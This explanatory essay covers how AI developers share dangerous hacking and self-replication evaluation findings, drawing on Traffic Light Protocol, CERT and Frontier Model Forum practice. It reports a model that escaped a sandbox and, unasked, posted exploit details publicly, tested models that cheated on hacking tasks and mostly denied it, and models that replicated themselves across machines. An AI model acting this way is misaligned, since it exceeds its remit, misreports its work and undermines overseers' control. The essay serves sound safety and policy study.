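# Sharing Dangerous-Capability Findings Among Frontier AI Developers Under Restricted Distribution

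## Capability findings and how security professionals share secrets

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do. A capability finding is a result, usually from an evaluation, showing that a model can or cannot do something dangerous. Some findings would help attackers as well as defenders, so a developer may share them only with named or vetted recipients who agree to limits on passing them on. This is called restricted distribution, and computer-security professionals have practised it for decades.

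Anthropic had to decide how to handle such a finding in early 2026. On 24 February it gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned many of them into working attacks, with little human steering. Anthropic also gave a pre-release version to outside testers, who tried it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model completed an entire attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other frontier model had completed.

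Several groups had a claim to hear about this. Software makers had flaws to repair, rival developers might soon have a model with the same abilities, and governments had their own networks to protect. In April Anthropic published an account of the results and chose to restrict the model to a small number of partners, who were to use it for defence in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the report on its test results, that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

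A finding of this kind holds only for the conditions of the test. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own simulated corporate network, using a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

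Negative findings can go out of date quickly. In the same round of tests, the model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. About five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, the Institute published results for a newer version. That version finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the Institute's post as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The bare statement "cannot complete Cooling Tower", shared in April, would have been wrong by the middle of May. A shared finding is useful only if it includes the model version, budget and tools used in the test.

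Evaluators also look for replication, a model's ability to obtain computing resources and run copies of itself without human help. Replication overlaps with hacking, since a model may have to break out of the machines it runs on before it can copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic described a partial case in which a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and it sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. The episode did not demonstrate replication, because the model did not show that it could reach its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which it would need to run independently of Anthropic.

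### What publication and secrecy cost

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of those forms apply directly to capability findings.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a capability finding, the equivalents are the code of a working attack and the elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools, software scaffolding or fine-tuning that drew the ability out of the model. An idea hazard can arise without such details. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building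 one. Announcing that a model can take over a corporate network has the same effect, because other groups learn that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard can arise even from facts already published. An attacker has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and public concern about an especially potent one shortens the search.

Cutting the technical details out of a report therefore addresses only part of the risk. When Anthropic published its results in April and held back the model, it accepted the idea hazard and the attention hazard in order to warn the public. Developers also have a commercial reason for caution. Bostrom's information hazards include the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, and a detailed evaluation report may reveal a good deal about how a company builds and tests its models.

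Bostrom wrote that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The greater harm of secrecy is that defenders can't act on warnings they don't receive. The AI Security Institute used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs, and it judged that more models with similar abilities would probably follow. A rival developer that isn't told about a finding may release an equally capable model without having run the right test.

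A private warning is most useful while attackers either do not know of the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Once other developers catch up, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and the delay has helped only if defenders used the time. Bostrom's categories can help a developer identify which parts of a finding are dangerous, but they cannot settle who should receive those parts, because he did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

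### CERTs, ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

The security profession faced a version of this problem on 2 November 1988, when a self-copying program later known as the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that it affected 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers within hours. The response was improvised. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, and people exchanging repairs by telephone and e-mail could not always be sure who was on the other end. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the network, then founded the first computer emergency response team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, so the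 new team would connect outside experts with affected users and government authorities. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who had led the response to the worm, later described the aim as a place where institutions could safely share what they did not want to make public.

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, began with an order from President Clinton in May 1998. He told federal officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone networks, to set up a private centre for exchanging security information. Under The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), the centre would gather information from companies, analyse and sanitise it, and distribute the result to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. It could also pass government information to industry. Clinton left the design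 to the private sector but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. On that model, the centre would have technical expertise but no regulatory or law-enforcement role. The directive described a single centre, but industries formed their own. Nineteen information-technology companies announced the fourth in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

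The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of four colour-coded labels. A sender marks a document with one of them to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. SecurityWeek's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 Brings Wording Improvements, Label Changes* dates TLP's creation to 1999, at Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre. Stikvoort (2009), in *Information Sharing Traffic Light Protocol*, credited the same body when he adapted the scheme for European response teams. According to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2022), TLP was created to encourage more sharing of sensitive information. The logic is that senders who can limit where a message goes will send messages they would otherwise withhold. TLP spread well beyond Britain and people interpreted it differently, so FIRST drafted common definitions in 2016 and put a second version into force in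 2022.

All of these arrangements depend on trust between people who may never have met. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, the historians Slayton and Clarke (2020) traced how the early response teams tried to extend that trust. In 1989 a second worm, WANK, infected computers around the world. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, made small errors, and failed to see that they were all looking at the same program. The following year the Carnegie Mellon team and ten others formed the association that became FIRST. To join, a new team needed a nomination from a member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, and commercial organisations had become the largest group, at 39 percent. A task force of members worried that commercial teams would struggle to cooperate because they competed with one another or had promised their customers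 confidentiality. Slayton and Clarke found that this worry seems to have faded as many early leaders moved from universities and government into private firms and the field grew.

That history offers AI developers only limited encouragement. The incident responders began as a small community centred on government and research networks and admitted competitors later, while frontier developers are competitors from the outset. Scherlis was glad that CERTs multiplied because he thought that if there had been only one, nobody would have trusted it enough.

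### Sharing, reporting and response

People in AI policy often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes information sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which runs in several directions and usually takes place before anything has gone wrong. The exchange depends on trust, because participants stop contributing if they fear that a disclosure will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. A developer shares information in this sense when it briefs an agency about a new capability or early results from its own testing.

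Incident reporting begins when an event meets set criteria. The developer formally notifies a designated authority, usually because a law or an order requires it to, and information flows only from the developer to the authority. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, often with incomplete knowledge. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead the response, and outside specialists or government agencies join in serious cases.

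By these definitions, Anthropic's results from the cyber ranges were information to share. Nobody had attacked a real network, so there was no incident to report or contain. The sandbox escape is harder to classify, because the researchers had asked for the escape but not for the exploit to appear on public websites. The FMF would share near-misses and early-warning signs through voluntary channels and keep formal reporting for events above a clear threshold, so someone still has to decide whether an episode like this one crosses it.

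The FMF's main worry is that under a badly drafted rule, taking part in a sharing forum could trigger reporting duties, which would make companies hold back. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would have to meet such duties, so the FMF's preference for narrow reporting rules also suits their interests. But the concern about incentives predates the FMF. Clinton's directive proposed a centre with no regulatory function and ordered studies of the liability that companies might face for taking part.

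The three security tools do not match the FMF's three categories one to one. CERTs began with emergency response and later became a channel for sharing as well. ISACs are for continuing exchange within an industry, and a TLP label can go on almost any message. All three developed around software flaws and attacks, which can usually be repaired or blocked, and a secret about a flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the repair. A capability finding has no equivalent repair, because fixing the flaws that one model found leaves its ability in place, and other models may acquire the same ability. The right tool therefore depends on the kind of finding. A coordinator that already deals with software makers may be a good recipient for a list of flaws that a model has discovered, but a poor one for the elicitation method that led to them. Evidence of replication is the hardest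 to place, because there is no software vendor to send it to.

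## What a capability finding contains and who can act on it

The claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold fits in one sentence, but the material behind it is much longer. It can include scores, descriptions of the test tasks, transcripts of what the model did, the elicitation method, software flaws the model found along the way, and results on the safeguards that should block misuse. Each part is useful to different people and harmful in different hands, so a developer that publishes or withholds all of it will usually release something harmful or hold back something useful.

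### The parts of a finding

Rival developers can use a threshold claim to decide what to test next, and governments can use it to decide whom to warn. The claim contains no technique for an attacker to copy, but it poses what Bostrom calls an idea hazard and shows competitors how far the company has got. It reveals more when it is more surprising. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee that the hacking abilities of new models were in line with long-running trends. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the top score on a software-engineering test would reach 87 percent a year later. The leading models then scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 93. If he is right, attackers could have predicted much of what an announcement would tell them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more surprised. Its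 July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had observed. The forecast Meserole cited concerned ordinary programming, so AISI's tests are a better guide to what an announcement about hacking reveals.

Scores help defenders judge how urgent a warning is and competitors see where they stand, but they can also help attackers choose a model. AISI publicly reported that one attempt at its simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them privately.

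A score can also mislead its readers. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not acknowledge it when asked. Even when a model fails without cheating, the result is ambiguous. The model may lack hacking skill or lose track of a long plan, and AISI notes that a count of completed steps cannot distinguish the two.

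Transcripts can help other evaluators with both problems. They are also among the most dangerous parts of a finding to release, since the transcript of a successful run contains a complete working attack. Competitors could also use them for adversarial distillation, which Meserole warned Congress about. In this practice, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, against the provider's terms. The student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and a large set of successful attack transcripts would be good training material for it.

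Task descriptions are safer to share. If an administrator knows that AISI's simulated network has about 20 machines and no active defenders, she can judge how closely it resembles her own. Another developer can use a fuller description to build a comparable test. But publishing the tasks in full would spoil them, because later models could train on the answers.

Interpreting a score requires knowing the elicitation method. AISI made no special effort to draw out the abilities of the open-weight models it tested, and it acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. A reader who does not know how hard the testers tried cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. But disclosing a good method carries risks, because an attacker could apply it to a model he already has and a competitor could use it to build better coding tools.

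Findings about software flaws have the narrowest audience. The maker of the software needs every detail, an attacker could use the same details immediately, and a rival AI company learns little of commercial value from them.

Results on safeguards are harder to divide. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The comparison serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but defenders can still use the percentages as a warning. A description of the exact techniques would mainly help attackers, and Z.ai cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

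### Threat indicators and software flaws

Security professionals mostly exchange simpler information. A cyber threat indicator, such as an attacker's address or a malicious file's fingerprint, can go straight into a firewall or virus scanner, and standard formats such as STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) let machines share it automatically. A report of a software flaw names the product and the affected versions, and the flaw usually gets a public catalogue number and a severity score. The obvious first recipient of the report is the company or group of volunteers that maintains the product.

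A capability finding has no standard format, and the recipient often has nothing to install or block. A hospital that learns that a model succeeded on a simulated network can only speed up the precautions it should be taking anyway. Meserole asked that sharing channels focus on meaningful and actionable information. For capability findings, that means the sender has to work out what each recipient could do differently.

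Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave the model GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Any software maker that publishes its fixes before delivering them to users can shorten that delay, and this finding is a good reason to do so.

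### Recent hacking results

AISI measures models' hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI used 70 of these tasks for its July comparison. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suited experts with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. The cyber ranges test long attacks.

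GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also rated GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as equal in hacking ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

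Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, remain ahead and are running out of unsolved tasks in the older tests. Citing Anthropic's system card, Meserole told Congress that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. AISI has since built harder ranges with stronger security measures. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well on three of these ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

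Results can differ sharply from one test to another. In July NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on tasks that require building an exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in 0 of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20 of 41. Anyone who had seen only that result would have expected open-weight models to take longer to reach the level of Mythos 5.

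### Recent replication results

Modern replication testing began by measuring separate skills. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four: obtaining resources, getting model weights, setting the model up on new machines, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, given ten tries at each task. RepliBench did not require any model to complete the whole sequence in one run.

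In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research placed a model on one test machine and told it to break into a second and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Among closed models, success rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81 percent for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and from zero for GPT-5 (August 2025) to 33 percent for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, also reached 33 percent. In a separate trial, Qwen spread across rented machines on three continents, making three successive copies in under three hours with no human help after the first instruction.

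These figures come from deliberately easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no defences. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied a large open-weight model, while Qwen3.6-27B had the lighter task of copying itself. Air and colleagues also excluded runs in which a model refused to take part. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 82 runs, or about 15 percent. The researchers tested whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) begins to approach that second question by adding a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down services that the model is running.

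The newest results concern much smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic reported that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the separate steps of self-replication but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match that level by the end of 2026, and Zhou and Freeman think replication across cheap household devices could follow soon after. The number of copies might take days to double, but there would be no central point to shut off.

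Defenders can act on these results much less directly than on hacking results, because a patch closes only one route. The people who can act are those who control models and computing power. Other developers can run the same test and guard their weights more closely. Cloud companies can look for machines that have begun running a model the customer did not install. Governments can plan how to shut down copies in several countries at once, because a single surviving copy could start the process again.

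Developers' own rules may not prompt them to tell any of these people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so a bad result no longer holds up a release. A company could therefore obtain a striking replication result without crossing any of its thresholds.

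### The Frontier Model Forum's biological tiers

The FMF's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the most explicit published scheme for dividing an evaluation's contents by audience, though it was written for biology. It has three tiers, and the FMF would share information with a wider audience only when highly confident that doing so is safe.

Tier 1 is for the public and covers the research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. They would also receive full accounts of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods, a detailed analysis of the results, and a broad description of how the testers enhanced the model. Tier 3 covers training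 data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. It is only for those who need this information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or national-security officials. The FMF suggests that details of a weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

For 8 of the 18 items in the scheme, the tier may change with the result. The main findings are normally public, but the FMF would hold back one that confirmed a specific new biological threat. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. When a developer relies on a finding that a model cannot do something, some experts argue that it should disclose more, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less dangerous detail to expose. The FMF's guidance on naming the model is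 less clear. In one passage it favours naming any model that is already public, but in another it would withhold the name of a model with a seriously exploitable weakness.

The experts disagreed about whether to publish elicitation methods, which the FMF calls model enhancements. Many wanted to, since other researchers need the methods to interpret and reproduce a result. Others feared that publication would show malicious users how to get more out of a model. The FMF therefore put the methods in Tier 2 and suggested, as a compromise, that a developer could publish the number of hours its testers spent, or a general principle such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only within trusted networks. The hours show whether the testers made a serious effort but aren't enough for anyone else to repeat the test, so the compromise gives outside scientists less than they asked for.

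### The tiers adapted to hacking and replication

The scheme needs some changes before it fits hacking and replication. It does not cover flaws that a model finds in other people's software, and it does not mention cloud companies, which matter a great deal for replication. The table is this reference's adaptation of the scheme, and the FMF has not endorsed it. An asterisk marks a part whose tier depends on the result.

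| Part of the finding | Hacking | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold claim* | Public, after a short private warning to software makers, other developers and governments | Public, after a short private warning to other developers, cloud companies and governments |
| Scores, with model version, budget and tools | Public | Public |
| Task descriptions* | Public: general design and a harmless example. Trusted network: full tasks | Public: general terms only. Trusted network: full tasks, for developers and government testers |
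| Transcripts* | Trusted network: edited excerpts. Private: complete working attacks | Trusted network: signs that a cloud company could detect. Private: complete successful runs |
| Elicitation method* (experts disagree) | Public: effort and broad principles. Trusted network: enough detail to repeat the test | Same as for hacking, but private if the method also works on open-weight models |
| Software flaws found | Private: the software's maker. Public: after users have had time to install the repair | Same as for hacking, though a repair closes only one route |
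| Safeguards* | Public: overall results. Private: working bypasses, until the developer fixes them | Public: overall results. Private: weaknesses in the protection of model weights |

The Palisade study is a hard case for this table. Air and colleagues published their code, prompts and run records, much of which the table would restrict to a trusted network. They had no unreleased model to protect, the open-weight models they used were already public, and they had built the simple targets themselves. Full publication also lets sceptics check a startling claim. But the same material makes it easier for others to build a better replicator, and the cloud companies that might have to stop one got no more notice than anyone else.

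### How long a finding stays worth restricting

Secrecy protects little once attackers can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* and caution that some rest on only a few tests. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), and Mythos Preview scored 165.

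Epoch appears to have counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the gap between releases was closer to four or five months. AISI, which does compare release dates, found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held".

General ability spreads faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. Such figures may be too low. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, although poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the difference.

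A developer can therefore reasonably plan on about six months for a broad claim about hacking, and a cautious one would assume four. The FMF's example of 12 months would be too long. A developer can give defenders more time by sharing before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Developers have to warn rivals even faster, since AISI dates both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to April.

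In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the security writer Tom Uren agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody can now confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That is a strong argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one against a delay of a few months. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used such a delay to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

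The six-month figure does not apply equally to every part of a finding. A software flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch, regardless of what open-weight models can do. An elicitation method may become more dangerous when an equally capable open-weight model appears, because attackers can then use the method on a model without effective safeguards. The figure also doesn't apply to replication, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Palisade and Anthropic have already published evidence that models can replicate under test conditions, so only the details can still be protected.

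Frontier developers also have little control over when the period ends. Z.ai, which is not an FMF member, delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An American company holding back a similar finding would have had those two weeks to finish warning people.

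## Traffic Light Protocol labels applied to evaluation results

After a developer sorts a finding into public, trusted-network and private parts, it still has to tell each recipient how widely they may share it. The Traffic Light Protocol is the obvious scheme to try first, because most of the people a developer would warn about hacking already know its colours. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* currently defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

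| Label | Who may receive the information | When a sender would use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it directly, such as the people in a meeting | Acting on it would put the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved at significant risk |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Recipients need colleagues' help to act on it, but spreading it outside the organisation carries risk |
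| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | As above, but clients also have to protect themselves |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, though never through public channels | It would raise awareness across the community |
| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

The Traffic Light Protocol defines an organisation as a group with formal membership and common policies. A community is a group that shares goals, practices and informal trust, and it can be as large as all the security practitioners in a country. Clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so paying for a chatbot does not by itself make someone a client of its developer.

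The sender, whom FIRST calls the source, chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. The source may add further sharing restrictions, which recipients must follow. Anyone who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows needs the source's explicit permission. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) gives three ways to get it: asking about the particular message, asking the source to add a written exception, or signing a standing agreement that lists the extra recipients.

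CISA also tells people in a discussion to treat unlabelled remarks as CLEAR unless the organisers have set a different default. On a call between two developers' safety teams, an unlabelled remark about a new result would count as public by default.

### Why FIRST added AMBER+STRICT

Before 2022, the definition of AMBER was inconsistent. Its headline restricted disclosure to the participants' organisations, but the text underneath let recipients inform clients and customers who needed to protect themselves. *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) summarised the old AMBER as restricted to participants' organisations only. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019), a FIRST document, included clients in its definition of AMBER but left them out of a later table of sharing rules.

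FIRST consulted more than 50 security specialists over three years, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. It split the AMBER label in two. Plain AMBER now allows sharing with clients, and a source who wants to exclude them must use AMBER+STRICT. The same revision renamed WHITE as CLEAR.

The audience for AMBER information also tends to grow as recipients pass it on. CISA explains that if a client could pass AMBER information to its own security provider as AMBER, the provider could pass it to other clients, and soon AMBER would mean the same as GREEN. CISA therefore tells government staff and corporate groups to re-mark the information as AMBER+STRICT before they pass it down. FIRST's definitions contain no such rule. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) 2.0* (Desiderá, 2022), a set of slides from Brazil's national CERT, listed the problem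 as work still to be done.

Networks and agencies still disagree about who may see AMBER material. CISA tells an organisation not to show it to an outside security contractor without permission. The financial sector's FS-ISAC, in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, allows sharing with contractors who are bound to confidentiality but does not mention clients. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), allows sharing with contractors, subsidiaries and the rest of a corporate group. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research bodies, allows sharing with its entire membership and members' clients by default.

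An ISAC's managers could argue that they may send AMBER+STRICT material to every member, because FIRST allows an "organisation" to be as broad as all the members of a sharing network. CISA forbids this, and so does *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) 2.0*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA). A developer writing to an ISAC would do well to state in the message whether members may see it.

### What a label does not do

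CISA warns that TLP is not legally binding and does not override legal duties. FIRST did not design it to cover encryption rules, handling rules or licensing terms. It has no procedure for vetting recipients. Its labels have no expiry date and do not limit how recipients themselves use the information.

The protocol's lack of limits on use and time matters most for capability findings. A rival can use an elicitation method to improve its own coding product without violating the label, as long as it doesn't pass the method on. FIRST lets sources add restrictions on sharing but does not mention restrictions on use, so compliance with a line forbidding recipients to train a model on a transcript would be voluntary. A claim about hacking may be worth restricting for only about six months, but it stays AMBER until the source relabels it.

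A non-disclosure agreement can fill most of these gaps. It can name the recipients, restrict them to safety work, set an end date and give the sender grounds to sue. It can also require the parties to obey TLP labels, much as FS-ISAC's operating rules do. But a lawsuit cannot undo the leak of a working attack. Lawyers also have to negotiate the agreement before anyone shares anything, so developers would need to sign it well before they have a finding to send.

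The US government has a stronger marking, controlled unclassified information (CUI), for sensitive unclassified material. An executive order and a federal regulation set the rules for protecting and sharing CUI. Agency staff must follow them, as ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the programme, reminded agencies in March. The marking covers only information that the government holds or that someone produces for the government. A developer therefore cannot put it on its own results, although an agency that receives them may be able to. A rival that got the same report directly from the developer would not have to follow the CUI rules.

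FIRST has also published a more detailed scheme, the Information Exchange Policy (IEP), a machine-readable form that accompanies the information and includes the TLP label as one field. In other fields, the sender states whether recipients must encrypt the information when they send it on, whether they may warn affected parties, whether they must name or conceal the sender, and whether they may resell it. The form also has start and end dates, so a sender can create an embargo by attaching one policy that restricts the information until a set day and another that permits sharing afterwards. If the two overlap, a strict default applies for that period, under which the information is RED, encryption is compulsory, and recipients may take no action that outsiders could see.

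IEP fits AI findings less well than this suggests. MacDonald and colleagues state that it is not a legal agreement either. Its "permitted actions" field has five settings, which range from no action to any action and mostly concern who might notice. None covers training a model. The ban on resale still lets recipients sell information they derive from what they receive, which is roughly what a competitor would want to do with an elicitation method. A sender who wanted stricter terms would have to put them in a separate licence and link to it from the form.

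The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) is simpler and adds a second colour for handling, which ANSSI puts on its operational information alongside the TLP colour. Under PAP:RED, recipients may work with the information only on isolated systems reserved for investigation. PAP:AMBER permits passive checks that an attacker cannot see, PAP:GREEN permits visible but unintrusive steps such as blocking an attacker's address, and PAP:CLEAR sets no limit. These limits are meant to avoid alerting an attacker, but most capability findings don't involve one yet. The isolation rule would still suit a transcript that contains a working attack. ANSSI also recommends encryption, access controls and logs of who opened the material. A developer could adopt these measures whatever labels it used.

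### An invented hacking finding, part by part

Suppose a developer called Alder is six weeks from releasing a model. In testing, the model takes over a simulated office network of 30 machines in 7 of 10 attempts, at about $60 per attempt. It succeeds in only 2 of 10 with ordinary prompts, and the improvement comes from tools that Alder's testers built. The model also finds a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program made by another company, Brook. The testers discover a trick that gets past the model's safeguards in 4 of 10 attempts. Alder decides to warn Brook, three rival developers, a government testing institute and an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for hospitals.

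| Part of the finding | Recipients | Label and added wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold claim and scores | Rivals and the institute | AMBER+STRICT, "CLEAR from release day" |
| Advice on updates and access controls | Hospital ISAC | GREEN, "for security staff at member hospitals" |
| General design of the test | Public, on release day | CLEAR |
| Full test tasks and edited transcripts | Evaluation teams at the rivals and the institute | AMBER+STRICT, under a contract that bars training on them |
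| One complete transcript | Two named testers at the institute | RED, for viewing on Alder's own computer |
| Elicitation method (the tools) | Evaluation teams at the rivals and the institute | AMBER+STRICT, under a contract that limits use to safety testing |
| Flaw in the file-transfer program | Brook | AMBER+STRICT, with a date for publication |
| Safeguard results | Public, on release day | CLEAR for the overall rate; Alder keeps the trick to itself until it has a fix |

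The table does not include plain AMBER. If Alder used it for the threshold claim, a rival that sells an AI service for finding software flaws could share the claim with that service's customers. These might include banks and software companies that are among the heaviest users of AI, and they would learn about Alder's model weeks before its release. Plain AMBER limits sharing to customers who "need to know", but the rival would decide which customers those were.

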